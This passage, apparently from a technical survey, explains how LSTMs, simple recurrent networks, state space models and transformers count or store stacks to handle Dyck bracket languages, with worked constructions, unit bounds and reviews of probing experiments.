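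Jiang therefore removed many directions, one after another. Removing 32 of them lowered the LSTM's above-chance accuracy by 57%, while removing 32 random directions lowered it by 28%, with wide variation between the four runs. For the transformer, the figures were 83% and 4%, so Jiang makes a weaker claim for the recurrent networks. Even with 100 of the 128 directions removed, a new probe identified the depth in the LSTM 42% of the time, compared with about 9% by chance.

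These interventions changed what one layer passes up to the next, so the cell states inside that layer could keep counting as before. Neither experiment directly tests the units that Suzgun and colleagues plotted. A direct test would overwrite one counter in a Shuffle-6 network, say from 2 to 0, and check whether the network stops predicting the closing bracket of that type and no other.

### How exact the learned counts are

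LSTM counts drift when the steps up and down are unequal or when the forget gate is slightly below 1. For a simpler network, these turn out to be the only things that can go wrong. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, analyse a recurrent network with one unit, no gates and no squashing:

```
h_t = U h_{t−1} + a    after an opening bracket
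h_t = U h_{t−1} + b    after a closing bracket
```

The unit starts at zero and should equal zero exactly when it has read the same number of opening and closing brackets. El-Naggar and colleagues prove that it does so if and only if U = 1 and a/b = −1.

A few short strings show why both conditions are necessary. A single bracket must leave the unit at a nonzero value, so neither a nor b can be zero. The string `()` must return the unit to zero, so b = −Ua. Then the unit ends at Ua(U² − 1) after `(())`, which is zero only if U is 1 or −1. But if U were −1, the unit would also be zero after the unbalanced string `((`. That leaves U = 1 and b = −a, which make the unit always equal a times the depth.

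The theorem ignores the order of the brackets, so `)(` counts as balanced. A single linear unit cannot treat negative counts differently from positive ones. *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) gives three corresponding conditions for a single ReLU unit. An LSTM counter with saturated gates satisfies the linear conditions, with the forget gate in the role of U. These conditions aren't strictly necessary for an LSTM, because its gates can respond to its own state and might correct an error.

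Training brought the linear networks close to the conditions, but they did not meet them. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde trained the networks on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets, and the weights came closer when the training strings were longer. In one task, the network had to classify the count as positive, zero or negative. On strings of 50 brackets, networks without bias terms averaged 51% after training on length 2, 67% on length 4 and 86% on length 8. If the three answers were equally common, a network that always distinguished positive from negative but never recognised zero would score about 67%. At least one network trained on length 8 got every 50-bracket string right, so weights that nearly meet the conditions can be accurate enough for strings of that length.

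In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argue that trained LSTMs don't learn to count exactly because the training objective doesn't favor exact counting. They built a three-unit LSTM by hand that has very large weights (127 or more) and is correct on aⁿbⁿ for every n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size under 3,360 combinations of settings and picked the one with the lowest validation loss.

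That network was correct up to n = 72, although its training data stopped at n = 21. From n = 73 it accepted strings with one *b* too few. One of its cells clearly counts, but its value doesn't reach 73 and ends slightly below zero. The role of the other two cells is unclear.

The trained network and the exact one have the same cross-entropy loss on the training data, 0.358, even though the trained network fails at n = 73 and the exact one never fails. The failure doesn't affect the loss because no realistic training set would contain a string that long. The grammar that generates the strings adds another *a* and *b* with probability 0.7, so the probability of reaching n = 73 is 0.7⁷³, or about five in a trillion.

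L1 and L2 regularization, two common methods of preventing overfitting, make the problem worse because they penalize the large weights needed to saturate an LSTM's gates. With the mildest L1 penalty that Lan and colleagues tried, the lowest loss they found near the exact network was about 250, compared with 17 near the trained one. But the trained network was trained without such a penalty, so regularization can't explain its failure.

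Lan and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on the principle of minimum description length. It is the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to encode the data using the network. They write each weight as a fraction, so 127 takes fewer bits than a much smaller number with many digits. The exact network scores 3,920 and the trained one 5,880, and no network they checked near the exact one scores lower. But they could check only a small sample of the possible weights, so a flawed network with an even lower score might exist elsewhere.

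Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended this work to Dyck-1, using recurrent networks with a freer structure than an LSTM. They started gradient descent from an essentially exact Dyck-1 network to see whether it would stay there, and it did not. Test loss rose from 0.8% above the theoretical optimum to 1.0% above it with no penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2.

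Abudy and colleagues conclude that standard training pushes networks away from perfect solutions. Without a penalty, though, the push is tiny. The test used only strings of up to 10 brackets, so it can't show how much sooner the changed network would lose count on a long string. The weights give stronger evidence, since describing them took about 148 bits before training and almost 4,900 afterwards, when the simple values that made the counter exact had gone.

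The minimum-description-length objective preserved the exact Dyck-1 network, which an earlier search had found using the same objective. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) found that networks trained with this objective generalize better from less data, on a benchmark that includes Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. But gradient descent can't minimize a count of bits, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population of networks and keeps the better ones. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to two days, while their gradient-descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer.

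### The failure on Dyck-2

More precise counting would not have let Suzgun and colleagues' LSTMs solve Dyck-2, because even exact counts don't determine which bracket is on top of the stack. The networks did poorly even on the training strings, with a median score of 35.82% and a best of 52.13%. On long strings, the best LSTM reached 1.46% and the best GRU 1.56%.

One error makes a whole string count as wrong, so a network that scores 0.2% could still get about 92% of individual positions right. Much of that accuracy is easy to achieve. Half of all positions in a valid string come just after an opening bracket, where the only legal closing bracket is the partner of the one just read. After a closing bracket, counts of each type are enough if all the open brackets are of one type. The network needs the order of the open brackets only when both types are open, as after `([()`.

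The cell states of the Dyck-2 networks are harder to interpret than those of the Shuffle-6 network. On a long string with repeated parts, the units of one LSTM follow repeating patterns, and on a nested string they rise and fall without matching any one depth. Suzgun and colleagues describe this as a complex but unsuccessful counting strategy. That seems plausible, but the plots don't show what the units are counting.

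Recurrent networks appear to master Dyck-2 in other experiments, but the choice of task matters greatly. Skachkova, Trost and Klakow (2018) removed the last symbol from complete Dyck-2 strings and trained networks to supply it. Their LSTMs and GRUs were almost perfect. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the task with a four-unit LSTM, which learned it within a couple of epochs and made no errors on the test set.

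The task is easy because a complete string with its last symbol missing has exactly one open bracket. In `[()](`, the square brackets balance and one round bracket is open, so the answer is `)`. One counter for the round brackets is enough, since the answer is `)` if the count is 1 and `]` if it is 0. The network could instead track only whether it has read an odd or even number of round brackets. Neither method requires remembering which of two open brackets came first. LSTMs can also learn to track this order, at least when the depth is bounded, but they need something more like a stack than a set of counters.

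## Storing a stack in a recurrent state with as few units as possible

Dyck-(k,m) is a finite-state language, so some recurrent network must be able to generate it, but the difficulty is keeping the network small. Korsky and Berwick describe a standard construction that has one unit for every pair of a state and a symbol. A unit is on when the finite-state machine has just read that symbol and arrived in that state. Each unit has a bias of −1 and receives 1 from its symbol and 1 from any active unit whose state leads to its own state when that symbol is read, so only the unit that receives both signals ends above zero.

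For Dyck-(2,3), with 15 states and 4 symbols, this takes 60 units. For 128 bracket types and a depth of 5, it takes about 9 trillion. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a depth of 3 would need about 10²⁰ units. With better general constructions, the number of units grows with the square root of the number of states, which is still exponential in the depth m.

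The construction uses more units than necessary because it gives each stack its own units. For example, the stacks `([(` and `([[` share no units even though they differ in only one bracket. A network that stores each bracket separately can reuse the same units for all stacks.

### A stack packed into one number

An older method needs very few units because it stores the whole stack as the digits of a single number, with the top of the stack as the first digit after the point. In Korsky and Berwick's version for two bracket types, the number is in base 5, with 2 standing for `(` and 4 for `[`. A push divides the number by 5 and adds a fifth of the new digit. A pop multiplies the number by 5 and subtracts the digit of the bracket being closed.

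| Read so far | Base 5 | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| `([` | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| `([(` | 0.242 | 0.576 |
| `([()` | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| `([()]` | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| `([()])` | 0 | 0 |

Different stacks get different values because the digits 0, 1 and 3 never occur. Korsky and Berwick first explain the idea in binary, with 0 for one type of bracket and 1 for the other, but in that version a stack of only the first type has the value 0, the same as an empty stack.

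A simple recurrent network can't do this with one unit, because its weights are the same at every step, but it must divide the number by 5 at some steps and multiply it by 5 at others. Korsky and Berwick therefore use two units, one that computes the result of a push and one that computes the result of a pop. The current bracket's input adds a large negative number to the unit for the other operation, and the ReLU then sets that unit to zero. At the next step, the network recovers the number by adding the two units.

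Using fewer units requires more precision in each. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) uses a similar code in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3, so each bracket takes two bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits and can hold 12 brackets exactly. If a thirteenth is pushed, rounding loses the bottom of the stack. If nesting depth is bounded, a fixed precision is enough for strings of any length, but a larger bound requires more precision.

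Hewitt and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that the number of bits per unit, p, stays fixed as k and m grow, so a deeper stack needs more units.

### Two copies in a simple recurrent network

The constructions divide the state into m stack slots. In the basic version, each slot has k units, one for each bracket type. A slot that holds a bracket has a 1 in the unit for that bracket's type and zeros elsewhere, and an empty slot has only zeros.

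In the simple recurrent network, slot 1 always holds the top of the stack. A push moves every bracket down one slot and writes the new one into slot 1. A pop moves every bracket up one slot, which removes the top one. Multiplying the state by a matrix can perform each shift, but the two shifts need different matrices. If the network could switch matrices depending on whether the bracket opens or closes, mk units would be enough, but it has only one matrix, W.

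The solution is the same as for the packed number, but uses whole stacks in place of single units. The network has 2mk units, divided into a push half and a pop half, and at any time one half is empty. Each step works as follows.

1. W adds the two halves together, which gives the current stack.
2. W sends this stack, shifted down by one slot, to the push half and, shifted up by one slot, to the pop half.
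3. The current bracket adds a large negative number to every unit in the wrong half. An opening bracket also adds a positive number to its own unit in slot 1 of the push half.
4. The sigmoid function turns every unit into 0 or 1.

After `([`, the push half contains `[` in slot 1 and `(` in slot 2. If `]` comes next, the push half becomes empty and the pop half contains `(` in slot 1.

The weights depend on a number β, large enough that σ(β) rounds to 1 and σ(−β) rounds to 0. W multiplies each stored value by 2β, and the bias is −β. In the correct half, a stored 1 gives 2β − β = β, which the sigmoid turns back into 1. A stored 0 gives −β, which becomes 0. In the wrong half, the input subtracts another 2β, so the result is −β or −3β and every unit becomes 0.

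The network therefore rewrites its whole memory at every step, and rounding removes any small error. A counter doesn't round its errors away, so slight differences in step size add up until the count is wrong.

### Slots that stay in place in an LSTM

An LSTM needs only one copy of the stack, or mk units, because its gates can treat each slot differently at every step. The first open bracket goes into slot 1, the second into slot 2, and each stays in its slot until it closes.

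The cell state holds the whole stack, and the output gate lets only the stack top through to the hidden state. The gates at the next step depend on the hidden state and the new bracket, not on the cell state. The hidden state is enough to locate the top, because the top is in its only nonempty slot.

| | Opening bracket | Closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | the new bracket, in every slot | zero |
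| Input gate | 1 in the first free slot, 0 elsewhere | 0 everywhere |
| Forget gate | 1 everywhere | 0 in the top slot, 1 elsewhere |
| Output gate | 0 in every slot below the new top | 0 in every slot below the new top |

On a push, the candidate contains the new bracket in all m slots, and the input gate writes it to only one. On a pop, the forget gate erases the top slot and nothing replaces it. Here is `([])` with three slots, with a dash for each empty slot.

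| Symbol | What the gates do | Cell state (slots 1, 2, 3) | Hidden state (slots 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | input gate opens slot 1 | `(` – – | `(` – – |
| `[` | input gate opens slot 2; output gate closes slot 1 | `(` `[` – | – `[` – |
| `]` | forget gate erases slot 2; output gate reopens slot 1 | `(` – – | `(` – – |
| `)` | forget gate erases slot 1 | – – – | – – – |

While the square bracket is open, the hidden state contains no information about the round one. The round bracket reappears there in the third row because the cell state has kept it.

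Each gate applies a sigmoid to a sum, with weights large enough that the output is 0 when the sum is negative and 1 when it is positive. The forget gate's sum for a given slot starts at 1.5. It falls by 1 if the stack top was in that slot and by another 1 if the new bracket is a closing one, so it is negative, at −0.5, only when both are true. For any slot after the first, the input gate's sum starts at −1.5. It rises by 1 if the top was in the slot before and by another 1 if the new bracket is an opening one, so it is positive only when both are true.

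The output gate is slightly more complicated because it depends on where the top will be after the update. Its sum for slot j starts at 0.5. The sum falls by 1 if the old top was in slot j or j + 1, or by 2 if the old top was higher. It rises by 1 for a closing bracket. In the third row of the trace, the sum for slot 1 is 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5, so the gate opens. With another opening bracket instead of `]`, the sum would be −0.5 and the gate would stay closed.

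The candidate depends only on the current bracket, so the LSTM uses its past only through the gates. The counter unit also relies on the gates, but it adds to one value repeatedly, whereas each unit here changes only when its own slot fills or empties. Unlike the simple network's stack, the LSTM stack is vulnerable to small errors in the forget gate, because it never rewrites a bracket that stays open. If the forget gate were 0.999 instead of 1, the bracket's value would shrink at each step, and after about 900 steps it would be too small for the gates to detect that bracket as the top of the stack.

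To generate the language, the network must also turn its state into probabilities. A linear layer tests which symbols are legal. An opening bracket is legal unless slot m is occupied, a closing bracket is legal only if it matches the type of the bracket on top of the stack, and the string may end only if all the slots are empty. Hewitt and colleagues choose the weights so that every legal symbol gets a probability above 1/(2k + 2) and every illegal symbol gets one below 1/(10k). This meets their definition of generating a language.

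A linear probe would find the depth in both networks, although neither contains a counter. Every occupied slot contains exactly one 1, so the sum of all the units is the number of open brackets. A probe can also read the depth from the LSTM's hidden state if it weights each slot by its number. So finding depth with a linear probe is not evidence that a network counts.

### Fewer units for each bracket

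With k units per slot for k bracket types, an LSTM needs 640 units to handle 128 types and a depth of 5. Numbering the types in binary takes far fewer units, since 7 bits per slot are enough for 128 types. In general, k types need ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits per slot.

Storing only the bits of a bracket type's code isn't quite enough. Suppose the four types A, B, C and D have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11. A slot that holds A then looks the same as an empty slot. Also, if the readout scores each type by counting the 1s that its code shares with the stored code, B and D tie when B is stored, because B's only 1 also occurs in D.

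Hewitt and colleagues solve both problems by also storing the complement of each bit, so 01 becomes 0110. Two codes then share a 1 for every original bit on which they agree. The table shows how strongly the readout for B responds to each of the four types.

| Bracket on top | Bits | Bits and complements | Score for B from bits | Score for B with complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | 0011 | 0 | 1 |
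| B | 01 | 0110 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 11 | 1100 | 1 | 1 |

The correct type always scores ⌈log k⌉ and every other type scores at least 1 less, so a single threshold separates them.

The complements are useful mainly because they give every bracket's code the same number of 1s. No bracket can then be mistaken for an empty slot, and the gates can locate the top of the stack by adding up a slot's units, whatever the bracket's type. Hewitt and colleagues justify the complements by the overlap between codes such as B and D, but a readout with negative weights could distinguish those codes without complements. For example, weights of −1 and +1 on the two bits give B a score of 1 and the other three codes scores of 0 or less.

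Each slot also has ⌈log k⌉ − 1 units with a constant value, which reduce the correct score to 1 and all others to 0 or less. In the LSTM, this value is −1, so the units of an occupied slot again add up to 1 and the gates work as before. Each slot has 3⌈log k⌉ − 1 units in total. The LSTM therefore needs 3m⌈log k⌉ − m units, and the simple network, which stores two copies of the stack, needs 6m⌈log k⌉ − 2m. For k = 128 and m = 5, the totals are 100 and 200. In the example with 100,000 words and a depth of 3, the LSTM needs 150 units instead of 10²⁰.

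The code uses fewer units than the basic version only when there are at least twelve bracket types. With four types, it uses five units per slot, compared with four in the basic version.

### The lower bound

No recurrent network can do much better, by a version of the counting argument that ruled out counters for Dyck-2. There are kᵐ strings of m opening brackets, each with its own closing sequence. If two of them left the network in the same state, it would have to treat every closing sequence alike after both, so it would go wrong after one of them. The network therefore needs at least kᵐ different states. With d units of p bits each it has at most 2^(pd), so

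```
2^(pd) ≥ k^m,   which gives   d ≥ (m log k) / p
```

The argument applies to any machine that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size, regardless of how it computes its next state or its output. The table compares the bound with the constructions for a depth of 5.

| Bracket types | Possible stacks | Bits required, m log k | Basic LSTM | LSTM with binary code | Simple network with binary code |
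|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 37,449 | 15 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 32 | 34.6 million | 25 | 160 | 70 | 140 |
| 128 | 34.6 billion | 35 | 640 | 100 | 200 |

Hewitt and colleagues call their constructions optimal because the number of units grows at the same rate as the bound, m log k. This ignores constant factors, which are not small. The code could be shortened by giving each slot one extra unit that is 1 whenever the slot is occupied, which the gates could use instead of the complements. A slot would then need ⌈log k⌉ + 1 units, and the LSTM for 128 types would have 40 instead of 100.

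A larger factor comes from p, the number of bits in each unit. The bound would allow two 32-bit units to hold all 35 bits, but the constructions store only 0, 1 or −1 in each unit. Using the remaining bits would require packing several brackets into one number again.

"Optimal" also refers only to the size of the state. An LSTM with 100 units that reads 256 kinds of bracket has well over 100,000 weights. The proof doesn't show whether training can find such weights.

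### Small networks without nesting, and without a stack

*On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) shows that the reduction in units has little to do with nesting, so it isn't evidence that recurrent networks are especially well suited to nested structure. The paper's main example is a language with no hierarchy, defined by an n-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it. A finite-state machine for this model needs a state for every possible sequence of n − 1 symbols, a number that grows exponentially with n. A recurrent network can instead keep those symbols in slots. It adds a new symbol with the same operation as a stack push, putting it in the first slot and moving the others down, and the oldest symbol drops out.

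They argue that a language can be stored in few units if its states are short lists and each symbol changes the list in a sufficiently simple way. They also prove that not every machine with a bounded stack can be compressed this way. So the small size of Hewitt and colleagues' networks explains how a recurrent network could handle nesting, but gives no reason to expect it to be biased toward nested languages.

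A network can also reach the same size without a stack. In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) construct a two-layer state space model, a recurrent network in which each layer's gates depend on that layer's input but not on its old state. The first layer counts the depth by adding and subtracting 1. The second stores the most recent opening bracket at each depth in a separate entry. The entry for the current depth then holds the bracket that would be at the top of a stack.

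The network doesn't need to erase a bracket when it closes. After `([]`, the entry for depth 2 still contains `[`, but the depth is 1, so the network uses the entry for depth 1, which is `(`. If another bracket opens, its entry overwrites the old `[`. Like the stack constructions, the network needs on the order of m log k units.

Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba, a widely used state space model, on bracket strings with k = 8 and m = 10. Two-layer models trained on strings of up to 700 symbols were essentially perfect on test strings of 700 to 1,400 symbols. This confirms that a model of this type can learn the language, but Sarrof and colleagues did not examine whether it had learned their method.

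Sarrof and colleagues point out that this second method resembles one that Yao and colleagues devised for a transformer. This matters when comparing the two architectures, because a recurrent network could use either a stack or a depth count with a lookup, and we could not tell which from its size and accuracy.

### What LSTMs learn with enough data and units

Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether LSTMs of the size they had calculated can learn Dyck-(k,m). They trained the LSTMs as language models with 2, 8, 32 or 128 bracket types (k) and a depth bound (m) of 3 or 5. Each LSTM had 3m⌈log k⌉ − m units, so the smallest had 6 and the largest 100.

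A random process generated the training strings, choosing at each point with equal probability among the available actions: opening a bracket, closing one or, on an empty stack, ending the string. The depth therefore wandered up and down, taking on the order of m² steps to fill the stack. Hewitt and colleagues allowed training strings of up to 84 symbols for m = 3 and 180 for m = 5, so that the longest would typically fill and empty the stack at least three times. With shorter strings, a network might do well with a shortcut, such as using the first bracket to predict the last. The test strings were longer than any in training, up to twice the maximum length.

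The score measured only how well the networks chose between types of closing bracket. A prediction counted as correct if the right type got more than 80% of the probability that the network gave to all closing brackets. The researchers averaged the results over the distances between opening and closing brackets, so that rare, distant pairs counted as much as common, close ones. After training on 20 million tokens, the median error of three runs was below 10⁻⁴ in all eight settings.

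With many bracket types, the networks can't have memorised the stacks. For 128 types, the training data contained only 0.03% of the possible stacks, and only 31% of the stacks in the test data had occurred in training. For 32 types, the figures were 15% and 58%. (The paper's text gives 0.3% for 128 types, but that would be over 100 million stacks, which 20 million tokens can't contain.) A network that had learned a separate state for every stack would fail on most of the test. But with 2 or 8 types, every possible stack appeared in training, so the networks could have memorised them.

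The score leaves out two parts of the task, detecting when the stack is full and detecting when the string may end. Hewitt and colleagues consider these easy because a counter can handle them. But without them, the study doesn't quite establish that the trained networks generate Dyck-(k,m) in the sense used in the proofs.

These results seem to conflict with those of the LSTMs that failed almost completely on Dyck-2. Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments help explain the difference because they used the same strict score and amount of training data as Suzgun and colleagues, but used larger networks and ran the task both with and without a depth bound.

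| Dyck-2 | Suzgun and colleagues | Bhattamishra and colleagues | Hewitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth bound | none | none, or 10 | 3 or 5 |
| Training data | 10,000 strings | 10,000 strings | up to 20 million tokens |
| LSTM units | 4 | 4 to 256 | 6 or 10 |
| A success is | a string with every prediction right | a string with every prediction right | a correct, confident closing bracket |
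| Runs reported | median of 10 | average of the 5 best settings | median of 3 |
| Result on longer strings | 0.20% | 75.1% without the bound, 99.6% with it | over 99.99% |

Network size and tuning probably account for the failure on strings of familiar length. Suzgun and colleagues' four-unit LSTMs scored at most 52% on their own training strings, whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTMs got 99.5% of new strings of familiar length entirely right. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that eight units were enough for this and suggest that more extensive tuning made the difference. They tried about 56 settings for each dataset and averaged the best five, which gives a higher score than a median of ten runs would, but selecting the best runs can't explain a gap this large.

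The amount of data can't be the main reason, at least for two bracket types, since both groups used 10,000 strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues also used one trained LSTM to generate every string up to length 10 that it classified as valid. It produced 1,619, exactly the number of Dyck-2 strings up to that length, including the empty one.

Depth explains most of the remaining errors on longer strings. When depth is unbounded, longer strings tend to be deeper, so a test on strings of 52 to 100 brackets includes deeper stacks than those in training. When Bhattamishra and colleagues limited the depth to 10 in both training and testing, accuracy on these lengths rose from 75.1% to 99.6% for Dyck-2 and from 50.7% to 95.1% for Dyck-4. With the same limit, accuracy on Dyck-2 strings of 102 to 150 brackets was 96.0%. When they instead kept the lengths the same and tested on depths above the training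 maximum of 15, accuracy fell gradually with each extra level. This is consistent with a stack that has limited room, but also with a stack packed into a number that runs out of precision.

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) trained LSTMs to choose between the two types of closing bracket in Dyck-2 strings of 100 symbols. With 50 units the error was only 0.38%, but the number of units needed to keep the error below 5% appeared to grow exponentially with the depth of nesting between a bracket and its partner. In Hewitt and colleagues' construction for two bracket types, the number grows by two units per level.

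Sennhauser and Berwick also trained networks of 10 units on odd depths only, and the error on the even depths was on average 5.9 times as high. They concluded that LSTMs learn a statistical approximation rather than the rules of the language.

The proof and the experiment are compatible because the proof is about the smallest network that could do the task and the experiment is about the networks that training produced. The later results do weaken the general conclusion, since Hewitt and colleagues' LSTMs were no larger than the theory required and still handled stacks that were absent from training. But the maximum depth in those experiments was 3 or 5, and every depth occurred in training. Generalising to a new combination of brackets is easier than generalising to a new depth, which may require a slot that was never used in training.

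### What trained LSTMs store

Hewitt and colleagues speculate that their trained networks perform stack-like operations, but they didn't examine the networks' internal states. Sennhauser and Berwick froze an LSTM with 20 units and trained a second LSTM to reconstruct the previous symbols from the first one's cell state and hidden state. When the fourth-to-last symbol was a bracket, the second LSTM got its type wrong less than 1.8% of the time if the bracket was still open and 33% of the time if its pair had already closed, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The second LSTM could not recover closed brackets from about ten symbols back.

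The LSTM had therefore learned to keep open brackets and discard closed ones, as a stack does. The result is also some evidence against the LSTM using a table with one entry per depth. Such a table keeps a closed bracket until another one opens at the same depth, so recently closed brackets should be easier to recover.

The depth was much harder to read from the state. Sennhauser and Berwick trained a single layer to predict it, and the predictions were off by an average of 7.04 with two units and 1.34 with 50. If the LSTM had used Hewitt and colleagues' slots, the same layer could have found the exact depth by adding up the cell state. This would not work with some other kinds of slot. For example, if a network stored one of two bracket types as +1 and the other as −1, the sum would be the difference between their numbers. The layer also couldn't read the depth from a stack packed into the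 digits of one number. Such packing is plausible, since Sennhauser and Berwick cite several studies in which recurrent networks trained on copying and palindrome tasks learned a code much like a binary expansion of their input.

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a small network with 32 hidden units to read the depth from the cell states of an LSTM that had learned Dyck-2, and it gave the right depth at every position of every test string. This is compatible with Sennhauser and Berwick's result, because a network with a hidden layer can decode depth from formats that a single layer can't. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the LSTM had a counter, or slots with a fixed sum. The tasks also differed, since Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTM had to detect when no bracket was open, while Sennhauser and Berwick's only had to choose a type when a closing bracket was due.

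To read the contents of the stack, Bhattamishra and colleagues attached ten linear classifiers to the LSTM's hidden state, one for each stack position, to predict whether that position held a round bracket, a square bracket or nothing. The classifiers could recover the stack even on strings of up to 150 brackets, although the training strings had at most 50. But the researchers trained the classifiers together with the LSTM, so the classifiers' errors also changed the LSTM's weights. The experiment therefore shows that an LSTM can learn to hold a readable stack of ten brackets if training rewards it for doing so, but not that training it to predict the next bracket is enough.

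The stack that these LSTMs learned also differs from the one in the proof. Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM has only the top bracket in its hidden state and the others in its cell state, where a classifier that reads the hidden state cannot detect them. Bhattamishra and colleagues' classifiers found all ten stack positions in the hidden state. To find out what kind of stack an LSTM learns from the ordinary task, one would have to train it only to predict the next symbol, freeze it, fit the classifiers to its cell state, and then change one stored bracket. If the network stores brackets in separate slots, replacing the bottom bracket should change the last closing bracket it predicts and leave the earlier ones unchanged.

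## How attention computes depth and finds the open bracket

A transformer has no running state to hold a stack, but it can still find the stack top. If every bracket is labeled with the depth just after it, the stack top is the latest opening bracket whose label equals the current depth. For example, if the depth is now 2 and the stack top is at position j, the depth was 2 just after j and hasn't fallen below 2 since, or the bracket at j would have closed. Every bracket that opened after j therefore raised the depth to 3 or more, so none has the label 2.

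Yao and colleagues used this fact to build a two-layer transformer. The first layer computes the depth at every position, and the second finds the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. The state space model that keeps one entry per depth works the same way, but it can update its depth one bracket at a time.

### Depth as an average

Each token starts as a vector containing a binary code for its bracket type, an openness bit o (1 for an opening bracket, 0 for a closing one), its position i divided by the string length n, and two empty entries for the depth. In the first layer, one head sets every query and key to 1, so all scores are equal and the head attends uniformly to the prefix. Each token's value is 2o − 1, which is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. These values sum to the depth d over the prefix, and attention averages them, so the head outputs d/i.

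For Dyck-1 this is almost enough, because dividing by i doesn't change whether a number is positive, zero or negative. *The Transformer Cookbook* gives a two-layer recognizer that works this way. Its first layer computes d/i, and a feed-forward network turns each negative value into a positive error and everything else into zero. The second layer averages the errors. The string is correct if the average error and the final depth are both zero. For `())(`, the four values of d/i are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The final depth is zero, but the third position contributes an error of 1/3, so the average error is 1/12 and the recognizer rejects the string.

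Even here, the division makes it harder to tell zero from nonzero values as strings get longer. The smallest nonzero depth average in a string of length n is 1/n, and the smallest nonzero average error is 1/n². A feed-forward network is continuous, so it needs a minimum gap between zero and nonzero values to output exactly 0 or 1. The *Cookbook* therefore either leaves the final comparison with zero outside the network or fixes a maximum length in advance.

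With several bracket types, the network has to compare depths at different positions, and it can't do this by comparing the averages. In `([](`, the depths are 1, 2, 1 and 2, but the averages are 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/2. Comparing averages would wrongly put positions 1 and 2 at the same depth and positions 1 and 3 at different depths.

### From a number to a direction

Even with the division undone, attention can't match depths represented as single numbers. Suppose the second layer used the exact depth as both query and key. At position 3 of `([](`, where the depth is 1, the first three tokens would score 1, 2 and 1, so attention would go to the `[`, which has just been closed. Rescaling or shifting the numbers doesn't help, because for a fixed query the score is a linear function of the key's depth. It is therefore highest at the greatest or smallest depth, and never at an intermediate depth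 alone.

Yao and colleagues solve both problems by storing the depth as a direction in a plane. With depth bound m, they take the point (m + 2 − d, d) and keep only its angle from the horizontal axis:

```
θ(d) = arctan( d / (m + 2 − d) )
u(d) = ( cos θ(d), sin θ(d) )
```

For m = 3, depths 0 to 4 give angles of about 0, 14, 34, 56 and 76 degrees. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when the depths are equal and below 1 − 1/(10m²) when they differ.

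The direction is also unaffected by the division, because dividing both coordinates of a point by i moves it closer to the origin along the same line without changing its angle. The network can compute both coordinates in divided form, since (m + 2 − d)/i = (m + 2) · (1/i) − d/i. It gets 1/i from another head with uniform attention, whose value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token.

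| Position i | Bracket | Depth d | Average d/i | Divided point | Angle | Unit vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | (4, 1) | 14° | (0.97, 0.24) |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 1 | (3/2, 1) | 34° | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 1/3 | (4/3, 1/3) | 14° | (0.97, 0.24) |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | 1/2 | (3/4, 1/2) | 34° | (0.83, 0.55) |

The remaining step is to scale each point to length 1. The network does this with layer normalization, a standard transformer component that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The network stores each coordinate together with its negative and sets all other entries to zero, so the mean is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. The standard deviation is then proportional to the point's distance from the origin, so dividing by it leaves only the direction. A ReLU step discards the negative copies, and the residual connection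 adds back the bracket type, openness and position.

The *Cookbook* calls this kind of code a layer-norm hash and gives a version that normalizes (x, 1, −x, −1), so it needs no bound on x. A standard transformer normalizes everything in the residual stream together, so unrelated entries would change the divisor from one token to the next. The *Cookbook* therefore makes a small change to the usual architecture, adding a linear map before the normalization to mask out the unrelated entries.

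Attention can match equal numbers without encoding them as directions. The *Cookbook* also describes a method for looking up positions that uses the query (x, 1) and the key (2y, −y²). The score is 2xy − y², or x² − (x − y)², which is highest when y equals x. To use this method for depth, a network would need the undivided depth and its square in every key. A transformer that tracks depth could therefore store it in at least two formats.

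### Looking up the open bracket

The second layer gives token j the following score when the query comes from token i:

```
score(i, j) = 20 m² · u(d_i)·u(d_j)  +  2 o_j  +  j/n
```

The first term gives higher scores to brackets at equal depth, the second to opening brackets, and the third to recent ones. Because of the factor 20m², a wrong depth lowers the score by more than 2 points, which neither of the other terms can offset. Here are the scores for position 3 of `([](`, with m = 3 and n = 4.

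| Token j | Depth term | Opening term | Position term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `(` | 180.00 | 2 | 0.25 | 182.25 |
| 2: `[` | 169.51 | 2 | 0.50 | 172.01 |
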